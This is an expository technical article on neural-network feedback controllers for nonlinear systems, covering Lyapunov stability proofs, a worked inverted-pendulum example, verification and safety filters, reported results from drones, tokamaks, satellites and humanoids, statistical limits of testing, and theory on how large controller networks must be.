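# Neural-network controllers for nonlinear systems and the search for formal guarantees

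## What a neural feedback controller is and what counts as a guarantee

A neural feedback controller is a neural network that steers a physical system while the system runs. Many times a second, it takes in measurements, such as the angle and speed of a joint, and outputs a command for the motors. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that covers such systems, is concerned with whether the controlled system will settle where it should and stay out of harmful states. For simple controllers, engineers can often prove both. Neural networks have done well on robotics control problems that simple controllers cannot handle, but Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) note in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that the networks are less transparent and have no built-in assurance of safety or stability.

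### Plant, state and closed loop

Engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state, written x, is the list of numbers that fixes how the plant will move next, given its input. A pendulum needs two numbers, an angle and an angular velocity. A standard quadrotor model needs twelve: three for position, three for velocity, three for orientation and three for rotation rates. The input u is whatever the controller can choose, for instance a torque. In continuous time the equations of motion take the form x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the rate of change of x. A controller is a rule u(x) that picks the input from the state, and plant and controller together form the closed loop:

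x′ = f(x, u(x)).

In discrete time the loop moves in steps, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(x(k))). Real machines mix continuous and discrete time, because the plant moves continuously while a computer reads the state at intervals and holds its command constant in between. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems in which the interval is 0.05 seconds for a pendulum and one second for a docking spacecraft.

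If f and the controller are both linear, the closed loop reduces to x′ = Mx for some matrix M. The loop is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of M has a negative real part or, in discrete time, a magnitude below one, so a finite calculation can determine stability for all starting states. Nonlinear plants have no such test. They can have several equilibria (states at which the loop stays if it starts there exactly), and, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, there is generally no simple formula linking the trajectory to the starting state.

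An engineer can still replace the plant with its best linear approximation at an equilibrium and check the eigenvalues. The result holds only in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and the calculation does not give its size. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, illustrates this with the one-dimensional system x′ = −x + x³. Near zero the cubic term hardly matters and the state decays to zero. It also decays to zero from x = 0.9, but diverges to infinity from x = 1.1.

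### The network as a control law

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. With one hidden layer the control law is

u(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and deeper networks repeat the inner step. A common choice for σ is max(0, z), which makes a ReLU network, a function that is continuous and linear in pieces. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, so the controller is an ordinary function that returns the same command whenever the state is the same. Nothing about it is hidden or random. The difficulty lies in its size and in the way its weights came about.

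Engineers usually obtain the weights in one of three ways, two of which are behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning, an existing expert (a human operator, or an algorithm too slow to run on board) supplies examples of states and the commands it gives in them, and a training program adjusts the network until it closely reproduces those commands. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network controls the plant in many trial runs, mostly simulated, and the program adjusts the weights to earn a higher reward. The controllers collected by Sasaki and colleagues include a network with one hidden layer of 500 units that learned from an expert to drive a unicycle model, and a docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 units that was trained by reinforcement learning.

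The third way to train a controller is against a certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once checked, prove stability or safety. The program trains the controller and the certificate together and penalises every sampled state at which the required properties fail. According to Dawson and colleagues, this penalty can replace the reward. The other two methods optimise closeness to an expert or total reward, and they favour stability only to the extent that it improves those measures.

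The expert is often model predictive control (MPC), which Grüne (2013) describes in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*. At each step the controller measures the state and uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of the next N inputs with the lowest total cost, subject to limits on the inputs and on the predicted states. It applies only the first input, then repeats the process. A proof must show that there is always an admissible sequence at the next step (recursive feasibility) and that the state converges. Grüne ensures feasibility by requiring the predicted state at the end of each sequence to lie in a set where some permitted input keeps the plant inside the set. With a suitable cost on that final state, the optimal total cost falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken, so the state converges. MPC therefore handles constraints and comes with a proof, but it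 has to solve an optimisation problem within every sampling interval. A network that imitates it needs only a few matrix multiplications, but the proof does not automatically apply to the network.

### Stability and the function that proves it

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes and also converge to it. Convergence alone does not guarantee that trajectories stay close. Dahleh and colleagues give a system in polar coordinates, r′ = r(1 − r) and θ′ = sin²(θ/2), in which every trajectory except the one resting at the origin converges to the same point on the unit circle. A small push in the wrong direction, however, sends the state all the way round the circle before it returns, so a robot arm with this property could make a full swing after a slight nudge.

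The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. For x′ = −x + x³ and the equilibrium at zero, it is the interval between −1 and 1. An invariant set is one that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The reachable set contains all the states the loop can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. A region of attraction describes long-run behavior, so reachable sets are better suited to a requirement with a deadline, such as "no collision in the next five seconds".

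Since nobody can follow infinitely many trajectories for an infinite time, proofs of stability go through a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion of the closed loop. The idea comes from energy, which friction drains from a swinging pendulum until the pendulum hangs still. In continuous time the rate of change of V is

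V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)),

the slope of V in the direction in which the state is moving. In discrete time V(next state) − V(present state) takes its place. Either quantity depends only on the present state, so nobody has to solve the equations of motion to compute it. A question about all future time has become an inequality about a function.

Tedrake states the theorem that extends this to a region of attraction. If the set of states where V is at most some number ρ is bounded, and V′ is negative throughout it except at the equilibrium, then the set is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. A trajectory can't leave the set because V would have to rise at the boundary, where V = ρ, and it never does. Inside the set, V keeps falling toward zero. For x′ = −x + x³, choosing V = x²/2 gives V′ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so the theorem recovers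 the exact region. Usually the theorem yields only part of the region. If a candidate V fails, we can't conclude anything about the plant, because another candidate may succeed.

The counterpart for safety is a barrier function, which separates the starting states from the forbidden ones. Checking its properties shows that no trajectory crosses from the starting side to the forbidden side.

### A pendulum worked in full

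The inverted pendulum of the ARCH competition, a yearly friendly contest between verification programs, is small enough to do by hand. A ball of mass m sits on a massless beam of length L, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque T. With θ the angle from the upright in radians and no friction, the equation of motion is θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + T/(mL²). The competition sets m = 0.5, L = 0.5 and g = 1. Writing x₁ for the angle and x₂ for the angular velocity gives

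x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = 2 sin x₁ + 8T.

Without torque, the upright position is an unstable equilibrium, and a small lean roughly doubles every half second. The linear control law T = −0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ pushes against both the lean and the motion. With this law, the second equation becomes x₂′ = 2 sin x₁ − 4x₁ − 2x₂.

For a candidate V, Tedrake's recipe is to linearise, which here means replacing sin x₁ by x₁, and to solve a small matrix equation for the quadratic function that falls at a chosen rate. Asking for V′ = −x₁² − x₂² in the linearised loop produces

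V = 1.25x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.375x₂².

This equals 1.25(x₁ + 0.2x₂)² + 0.325x₂², so it is positive everywhere except at the origin. Its rate of change along the true, nonlinear motion is

V′ = (2.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)x₂ + (0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂)(2 sin x₁ − 4x₁ − 2x₂).

Let r = 1 − sin(x₁)/x₁, with r = 0 at x₁ = 0. This number measures how far the sine has bent away from the straight line. Putting sin x₁ = (1 − r)x₁ into V′ and completing the square leaves

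V′ = −(x₂ + 0.75r x₁)² − x₁²(1 + r − 0.5625r²).

For |x₁| up to 1.8, r lies between 0 and 0.46. The last bracket is then at least 1, so V′ is at most −(x₂ + 0.75r x₁)² − x₁², which is negative unless x₁ and x₂ are both zero.

The last step is to find a set V ≤ ρ that fits inside the strip |x₁| ≤ 1.8. Rewriting V as 0.375(x₂ + ⅔x₁)² + (13/12)x₁² shows that V ≤ 3.5 implies |x₁| < 1.798, so the ellipse V ≤ 3.5 is a proved region of attraction. A pendulum released at rest up to 1.67 radians from the upright, a little below the horizontal, will come back up and settle. The competition's starting box (angles from 1.0 to 1.175, velocities from 0 to 0.2) lies well inside the ellipse, since V is at most 1.86 there.

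V falls on the whole plane, not just in the strip, because r never exceeds 1.22 at any angle and the same algebra applies. But the proof assumes that the motor can deliver whatever torque the control law specifies. Within the ellipse that torque reaches 0.97, almost four times the largest torque that gravity exerts on this pendulum. The proof also assumes that the torque changes continuously, while the competition holds it constant for 0.05 seconds at a time. Finally, the competition requires the angle to lie between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start. V alone shows only that the angle never exceeds 1.31, so proving that the controller meets this requirement calls for reachable sets.

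### When the law becomes a network

Replace the two-term law by a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The controller now has 4,417 adjustable numbers in place of two. Let e(x) be the difference between the network's torque and the linear law's. The rate of change of V picks up one extra term:

V′ = (V′ under the linear law) + (4x₁ + 6x₂) e(x).

With a tight bound on e(x) at every state, most of the old proof would still apply, but training does not provide one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) notes that networks train on a finite set of samples, while stability has to hold over the entire domain.

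Errors in the network's torque matter most near the upright, where the terms that make V fall shrink with the square of the distance but the error term shrinks only in proportion to it. Any fixed error therefore makes V rise at some states close enough to the upright. If the torque is too high by a constant 0.01, about one per cent of the largest torque in the ellipse, V rises at some states up to 0.07 from the upright. The upright is then no longer an equilibrium, and the pendulum comes to rest leaning by 0.04 radians, a little over two degrees. That lean would be harmless for many machines, but coming to rest near the upright is a different property from the one proved above.

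Completing the square no longer works either, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and V′ has to be negative on every piece. A program can split the region into small boxes and bound V′ on each, which works well in two dimensions. With ten divisions per axis, the pendulum needs 100 boxes but a twelve-state quadrotor needs a trillion, so practical programs split only where their bounds are too loose. The quadratic V may also fail to satisfy the inequality when the control law is nonlinear. Researchers then train a second network to serve as V, which adds its own weights to the inequality.

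### Four kinds of assurance

The literature uses the word "guarantee" for several things that differ in strength.

*Proof after training.* The engineer freezes the network and gives it to a sound verifier, along with a model of the plant and a candidate V. A sound verifier is a program that never reports a false property as proved. The verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "verified" result covers every state in the region, including untested ones, but it applies only to the model, not to the physical plant. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, point out that if verification is left to the end, the finished controller may lack the property, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove it.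 They verify throughout training instead. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) also uses the verifier's bounds during training, and still runs a full verification afterwards.

In a *guarantee by construction*, the controller's structure ensures stability whatever values the weights take. A simple version for the pendulum sets the torque to the linear law minus (4x₁ + 6x₂)p(x), where p is a ReLU network whose last operation makes its output non-negative. The extra term in V′ is −(4x₁ + 6x₂)²p(x), which is never positive, so the ellipse remains a region of attraction before, during and after training. However, at each state the network can add torque in only one direction, so the controller cannot represent many stable laws.

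A related approach builds error tolerance into the controller that the network copies. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the MPC is robust to command errors up to a set limit, and a network whose error stays within that limit keeps the MPC's safety and stability. The guarantee still requires showing that the network's error stays within the limit.

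A *statistical bound* comes from randomly sampling states instead of checking every one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) imposes the certificate's conditions at a finite number of randomly drawn states and concludes, with high confidence, that the probability of violating them is small. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) draws random starting states and disturbances, runs the closed loop, and derives a confidence level for success from the resulting trajectories. Sampling avoids dividing the state space into boxes, so it scales to plants that a verifier cannot handle.

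But a set of violating states may remain, and its position matters as much as its size. In the pendulum with a torque error of at most 0.01, all the violating states lie in a disc of radius 0.07 around the upright position. The disc covers less than a thousandth of the ellipse, so a thousand uniformly random states would include about one from the disc, but every trajectory that converges to the upright position ends up in it.

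*Protection during operation.* A safety filter sits between the network and the motors. Its monitor computes a margin of safety for the present state and the proposed command, and its intervention rule changes the command when the margin is too small. For the pendulum, V′ depends linearly on the torque, so a filter can work out which torques make V fall fast enough. If the network's torque is among them, the filter passes it through; otherwise, it substitutes the nearest torque that is. Dawson and colleagues describe this filter in general form. The Simplex architecture switches to a verified baseline controller when safety is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this architecture through work on self-driving cars. Predictive filters let a command through only if a safe backup trajectory would still exist after it.

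In this case the assurance applies to the filter, however bad the network behind it is. That makes filters attractive for networks too large to verify, but according to *Physical AI* (2026) they need up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective commands that the plant can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails. Filters that rely on a backup controller assess the network's plan only through the backup manoeuvre, a limitation that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) considers underappreciated. They can therefore block a safe plan because the backup could not have completed it. Most filters also enforce only local safety, such as avoiding the next collision, so a vehicle may obey its filter at every step and still end up unable to finish its journey.

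## What deep controllers have done in practice and what trials can establish

Neural controllers have beaten champion drone pilots, held fusion plasmas in place, walked humanoid robots over stepping stones and turned a satellite in orbit. Their developers reported test results but did not prove that the closed loop was stable or safe. Successful trials support only a limited claim about how often the machine will fail.

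### Drone racing and plasma control, 2022 and 2023

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced a quadrotor system called Swift against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Its network takes in 31 numbers (the drone's estimated state, the position of the next gate and the previous command) and outputs a thrust and three rotation rates. It has two hidden layers of 128 units, with about 21,000 weights in total. The team trained it in simulation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The main training run covered 100 million control steps and took 50 minutes on a workstation. They then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the drone differed from the simulator, added those differences to the simulation and trained the network further.

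Swift won 15 of 25 races. Four of its ten losses came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying too slowly. The team had not trained Swift to recover after a crash, and its vision system relied on the track looking the same as it did during training.

The year before, Degrave, Felici and colleagues had used a network to control hot plasma in a Swiss research tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that confines the plasma with magnetic fields (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but makes its position unstable, so the controller has to keep correcting it. One network with 266,280 parameters read about 90 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The team trained it entirely in simulation, usually for one to three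 days.

In the basic test, which lasted just under a second, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres for the plasma's boundary. Degrave and colleagues had considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable aims. Another controller kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The tracking errors come from individual experiments, so they don't provide a failure rate. The team left the analysis of robustness to future work.

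### Results from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used a single camera and no external tracking, as Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues report in *MonoRace* (2026). Swift had passed its commands to a conventional low-level controller, but the Delft network controls the motors directly, 500 times a second. The team trained several versions with PPO and used domain randomisation, randomly varying the simulated drone's physical parameters, mostly by 40 or 50 per cent. The most reliable version completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of the mishaps came from development or hardware problems. A faster version, which won the time trial, completed five of seven flights. In both crashes, the accelerometer had reached the limit of its range and corrupted the drone's estimate of its own state.

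Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit, on a 4.2-kilogram satellite called InnoCube. The network sends torque commands once a second to three reaction wheels, small flywheels that turn the satellite by speeding up or slowing down. The team trained it in simulation with a variant of PPO. On 17 December 2025 the controller performed seven manoeuvres in a row, each time bringing all three axes to within one degree of the target after 44 to 96 seconds. The team measured the results only with gyroscopes, so the figures include the gyroscopes' errors.

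The humanoid studies report more trials. In *STEP*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 98 successes in 100 trials on stairs, a 40-centimetre platform, a 70-centimetre gap and stepping stones, including trials in which the robot climbed stairs backwards without seeing them. In *SOLO*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) ran ten trials on each of seven terrains and had one failure, on stepping stones. Their robot also walked a 1.5-kilometre outdoor route without a reset or physical help. Both teams trained their controllers with PPO in simulation. Whole courses have proved harder than single obstacles. In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid completed a 50-metre course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones in six of ten attempts. Failures came from its feet catching the edges of stones and stairs, and from the swinging of a two-kilogram load it carried in some runs.

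Matches test Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, against human opponents who try to make it fail. Heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite non-professional players in April 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026, and Ace beat seven of them at least once. It won every match against Miu Hirano, a former world number five, but only a third of those against Ryuzaki, and it lost to Ono.

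### How the designers chose the network's size

These networks range from roughly 10,000 weights in the Delft drone and the satellite to about 4.5 million in Ace, and nobody derived a size from a stability requirement. Kaufmann and colleagues give no reason for the size of their network. In the tokamak, the computer had 50 microseconds per cycle to evaluate the network, so Degrave and colleagues chose one that fitted into the processor's fast memory. They compared sizes for the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not used afterwards. Training with a critic that had memory and 718,337 parameters produced better controllers than training with a memoryless one that had 3.4 million, so in that case structure mattered more than size.

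The networks on the Delft drone and the satellite each have three hidden layers of 64 units. The drone's network had to run on a small flight processor, and all six competition versions have the same layout. The satellite's computer evaluates its network in only 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, so it had time to run a larger one.

Sony AI widened both of Ace's networks because the larger versions earned substantially more reward in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), a simulation study of recovery from a spin, uses hidden layers of 256 and 128 units because smaller networks failed to capture the aircraft's nonlinear dynamics and larger ones took more computation to run. Comparing network sizes can find one that does well in the tested situations, but it doesn't show that the same size is enough elsewhere.

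### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 0.05, because with any higher failure rate a clean run of that length would occur less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

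For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. It takes 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one per cent, and 3,000 to show that it is below a tenth of a per cent. With one failure the numerator rises to about 4.7, and with two it rises to about 6.3.

The approximation is too rough for very short runs. The limits below come from the exact binomial calculation.

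| Trials | Number | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid on mixed terrains, Lyu and colleagues | 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| Humanoid on seven terrains, Sun and colleagues | 70 | 1 | 6.6% |
| Most reliable racing drone, Bahnam and colleagues | 43 | 5 | 23% |
| Satellite manoeuvres, Djebko and colleagues | 7 | 0 | 35% |
| Humanoid on a whole course, *RPL* | 10 | 4 | 70% |
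| Humanoid on a 1.5 km route, Sun and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 95% |

The limits are much higher than the observed failure rates, and pooling trials makes them look lower than they are for any single task. Sun and colleagues' robot climbed stairs ten times out of ten, but ten successes still allow a failure rate of up to 26% on those stairs. The limit also applies only if the calculation includes every attempt, so it doesn't hold when a team keeps trying until one run succeeds and reports only that run.

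Counting individual steps does not strengthen the evidence. At half a metre per step, the 1.5-kilometre walk contains 3,000 steps. If the steps were independent, a robot that fell once in a thousand steps on average would have a 5% chance of finishing such a walk, so a limit of one fall per thousand steps is the same 95% limit in different units. The steps are not independent. Sun and colleagues argue that short trials reset small errors, whereas in a long run they persist and compound. Even without that effect, risks add up along a route, so a robot with a 98% chance of passing each obstacle has only a 60% chance of passing 25 in a row.

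The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, with the same mix of terrains, speeds, lighting, wear and faults. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, for example, their controller's success rate on stepping stones fell from 93.8% at one difficulty setting to 74.9% at a harder one.

### A billion flight hours

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 billion hours without such a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. One catastrophe during that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. If engineers retrain the network, the earlier hours no longer give a limit on the new controller's failure rate.

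Simulation runs faster than flight but still falls far short of the hours needed. For the last stage of training, Djebko and colleagues budgeted a billion one-second steps, or about 278,000 hours (32 years) of simulated operation, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the requirement. A million one-hour simulated flights without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to three per million hours, still 3,000 times too high.

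### Is testing enough?

The case for relying on tests starts from precedent. Engineers accepted many of the machines now in service largely because they passed their tests, and the conventional controller on InnoCube is a small example. Its designers tuned it by hand in simulation, much as Djebko and colleagues trained the network in simulation. On this view it is unfair to ask more of a controller just because it is a neural network. (Conventional laws of this type do have textbook stability proofs for an idealised satellite, which the network lacks.)

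Tests also exercise the whole machine, whereas a stability proof usually covers only the equations in the model. In the Delft drone, a long camera cable picked up interference and corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. Flight tests revealed both this fault and the accelerometer problem, and the team fixed them. A Lyapunov function for a drone whose state is known exactly would have revealed neither. With the accelerometer correction, the fast controller completed all three flights, but three flights are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63%.

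Simulation can also supply many trials. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, and they argue that their controllers' success on the real machine justifies using the approach to test the control of future tokamaks. Bahnam and colleagues call randomised simulation a "powerful and reliable tool" for predicting real performance. Their drone's measured lap times closely matched the simulated averages, and on the fastest lap it kept flying even though some measured forces exceeded the range used to test it in simulation. InnoCube's wheels sometimes didn't respond for up to 20 seconds after switching on, a fault missing from the simulation, but the network still reached its target. Most machines also don't need a failure rate as low as aviation's. Ace, for example, loses a point when it misses a ball.

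The main objection to this case is that trials mostly sample the states the machine usually visits, while a dangerous state may arise only from an unusual combination of speed, angle and fault. If such a combination comes up once in 100,000 runs, a thousand random runs have about a 1% chance of including it. The pendulum's torque error showed that a tiny set of bad states can matter. A network may perform well at nearly every tested state and still fail to stabilise the plant. More simulation helps only if engineers sample the right combinations, including faults they may not have thought of.

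NASA test-flew neural-network flight controllers from 2006 to 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that, with faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations, which the pilot's own corrections help to sustain. The flights revealed this problem but could not rule out others. In 2009 NASA began a new project aimed at making adaptive controllers simpler and thoroughly verifying their safety.

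The 3/n limit from simulated trials applies only to failures in the simulator. Bahnam and colleagues found that simulation predicted real crash rates less well than real lap times, because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the vision system. A safety argument depends on the crash rate. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three alternative controllers, including one trained with domain randomisation. All three completed the track in an idealised simulation, but none completed a single lap with realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics. Randomisation did work for the Delft drone, so its value seems to depend on whether the random variations cover the ways the real machine differs from the model.

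Li and colleagues conclude that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot give. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*, the MIT researcher Lujie Yang makes the same point about humanoids and robot dogs, though Yang finds their performance impressive. The argument is strongest for rare states, which testing can miss but a proof covers. It is weaker for differences between the model and the real machine, because a proof based on the wrong equations can be as misleading as a simulation based on them. Even a controller with a proof therefore needs trials on the real machine to check the model.

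Where a failure does little harm or is easy to stop, a modest number of trials may be enough. Djebko and colleagues ran a monitor alongside their network to switch it off if the satellite, InnoCube, turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. InnoCube would then tumble, but solar panels on every long side would still collect enough power, and its operators could reset it later. An aircraft in flight has no comparably safe state when its controller switches off.

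## How large and how deep a controller network needs to be

The designers of the drone, tokamak and satellite controllers chose a network size by trial or according to what the processor could run. Mathematicians have studied what size is certain to be enough for a given plant and task. Some of their answers are explicit formulas, but most of these give sizes that are far larger than any network in use and grow exponentially with the number of states.

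### What universal approximation leaves out

The usual starting point is the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko proved in 1989 for networks with S-shaped activations. For any continuous function on a box, such as a control law u(x), and any positive tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the box.

The theorem does not give the number of units needed. It also assumes that the control law is continuous, and it concerns only how closely the network approximates that law, which does not by itself guarantee that the closed loop is stable.

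Later results supply a growth rate for the number of units, which Sperl, Mysliwitz and Grüne (2025) set out in *On the existence and neural network representation of separable control Lyapunov functions*. Suppose the function has n inputs and p continuous derivatives of limited size. With M smooth units in one hidden layer, the error can be as low as a constant times M^(−p/n). Turned round, an error of ε takes a number of units proportional to

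ε^(−n/p),

and no better rate is possible for the whole class of such functions. With p = 1, halving the error multiplies the number of units by 2^n, which is 4 for a pendulum and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve states. With p = 2 the quadrotor's factor drops to 64. Mathematicians call this exponential growth with the number of states the curse of dimensionality. The constant in front also depends on n in a way the theorem leaves open, so the rate describes growth and does not give an actual size.

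As in the leaning pendulum example, a uniform error bound alone can prove at best that the state ends up near the equilibrium, so a close approximation does not guarantee stability either.

### Why one hidden layer can be too few

*Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets* (Sontag, 1992) shows that the theorem can mislead in a more basic way, because the control law a plant needs may not be continuous. Sontag separates direct problems, which require approximating a continuous function, from inverse problems. In an inverse problem, the designer knows which outcome each command produces and needs a rule that gives a command for each wanted outcome. Such a rule is a one-sided inverse, and it has to pick one command when several produce the same outcome.

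When several commands produce the same outcome, a rule that picks one command for each outcome may have to be discontinuous. Suppose a command v produces the outcome y = v³ − 3v. Only one command produces each outcome below −2 or above 2, and it lies below −2 in the first case and above 2 in the second. Three commands produce each outcome between −2 and 2. The lowest branch of commands ends at v = −1, where y reaches 2, and the highest begins at v = 1, where y is −2. No continuous rule can move from the lowest branch to the highest as y increases, so every rule that covers all outcomes has a jump somewhere.

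Sontag's theorem concerns networks of threshold units, whose output is either 0 or 1. The output of such a network can jump, and with a single input, one hidden layer can put a jump anywhere. With two states, each first-layer unit switches on across a straight line in the plane of states. A network with one hidden layer only adds up the units' outputs with fixed weights, so any jump in the command at a line is the same size along the whole line.

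When a pillar stands between a vehicle and its target, the steering command has to jump from left to right across the centre line, because vehicles on either side of the line go round the pillar different ways. Close to the target, no such jump is wanted. A second hidden layer lets the network confine the jump to the area where it is needed, because each unit in that layer can be made to switch on only when several first-layer units are on together, which marks out a polygon.

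Sontag's 1991 report *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems* gives the general theorem. It covers discrete-time plants, x(k+1) = P(x(k), u(k)), with P sufficiently smooth, under two assumptions. Some linear law must stabilise the plant near the equilibrium, and from every state some sequence of inputs must lead to the equilibrium. Without the second condition, no controller of any kind could work. Then, for any closed and bounded set of starting states, some network with two hidden layers of threshold units stabilises the plant from every state in the set. The network also has direct connections from inputs to outputs, which add a linear term. Without that term, it could output only finitely many different commands. One hidden layer is enough for linear plants, but for some nonlinear plants and sets of starting states, no network with one hidden layer works, however many units it has.

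Sontag's example is a robot arm with four joints that moves in a plane. Unmeasurable disturbances act on the first two joints. The controller receives the target position of the tip and the current angles of those two joints, and must find angles for the other two that put the tip there. For a particular choice of link lengths and joint limits, a network with two hidden layers can solve this problem, but a network with one cannot.

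The result gives no number of units, and Sontag did not intend it as a design method. The 1991 conference version describes its purpose as exploring the ultimate limits of different network layouts. Applying the result to present-day controllers also requires care, because they mostly use ReLU or tanh units. The negative half still holds for tanh. The positive half relies on jumps, but a network of ReLU or tanh units is continuous at any depth. It can only replace a jump with a steep slope, and somewhere on that slope the vehicle steers straight into the pillar. Some nonlinear plants have no continuous controller that can control them as required, as Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020) acknowledge in *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*. They therefore assume that a continuous controller exists when deriving their size formula for ReLU networks.

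### Copying a predictive controller exactly

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear limits on states and inputs, the model predictive control (MPC) law is continuous and piecewise affine. The state space splits into regions with flat sides, and in each region the command is u = Kx + g, with its own K and g. ReLU networks also compute continuous piecewise affine functions, so a network can reproduce the MPC law exactly.

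Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, derive a size for it. They start from the fact that any piecewise affine function with one output is the difference of two convex ones. A convex piecewise affine function is simply the largest of its affine pieces f₁, f₂, …, so the network only has to compute a maximum, and it can do so with n + 1 units per layer. First the engineer rescales the state so that all its entries lie between 0 and 1. In every layer, n units then pass the state on unchanged, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers alone. The remaining unit computes

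hₖ = max(0, fₖ₋₁(x) + hₖ₋₁ − fₖ(x)), starting from h₁ = 0.

The sum fₖ(x) + hₖ is the largest of the first k pieces. Each additional piece requires one more layer, so the depth equals the number of pieces. A plant with m inputs needs 2m such networks, two for each input.

Karg and Lucia try this on an oscillator with two states and one input. With a horizon of one step, the MPC law has five regions and splits into two convex functions of three pieces each. Two networks of width 3 and depth 3, with 37 weights each, are therefore enough. Karg and Lucia trained the networks on 1,000 random states and stopped once the largest error was below 0.001, which they regard as exact.

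The MPC's stability proof also holds for an exact copy, because the two are the same function. However, the number of regions to copy can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. Deep networks may help, since the number of linear regions they can have also grows exponentially with the number of layers. With two inputs and ten units per layer, the bound that Karg and Lucia quote rises by a factor of at least 25 with every added layer. A network with five hidden layers and 481 weights can thus have more than 390,000 regions. But 481 weights cannot set 390,000 gains independently, so a small deep network can match a law with very many regions only if the regions follow a pattern that the network can reproduce. Karg and Lucia see more promise in approximating the law than in copying it exactly.

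### A size formula for nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant nobody usually has the law in hand, let alone its regions. Ferlez and colleagues manage without it. They assume only that some suitable controller exists and that its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the command to change in the state, is at most a known number K. The controller must also have some robustness to spare: it has to meet the specification even if something displaces the state by up to δ at every sampling step. A ReLU network can then meet the same specification, without the displacements, if it has room for N linear pieces, where

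N ≥ m · (n! · Σ 2^(2k−1)/(n−k)!) · (ext(X)/η)^n

and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. Here n is the number of states and m the number of inputs. X is the region of states in which the plant operates, and ext(X) is the length of its longest side. The last symbol, η, is the side of a small cube. It equals μ/(6K), where μ is the largest difference in command that the plant can tolerate over one sampling step.

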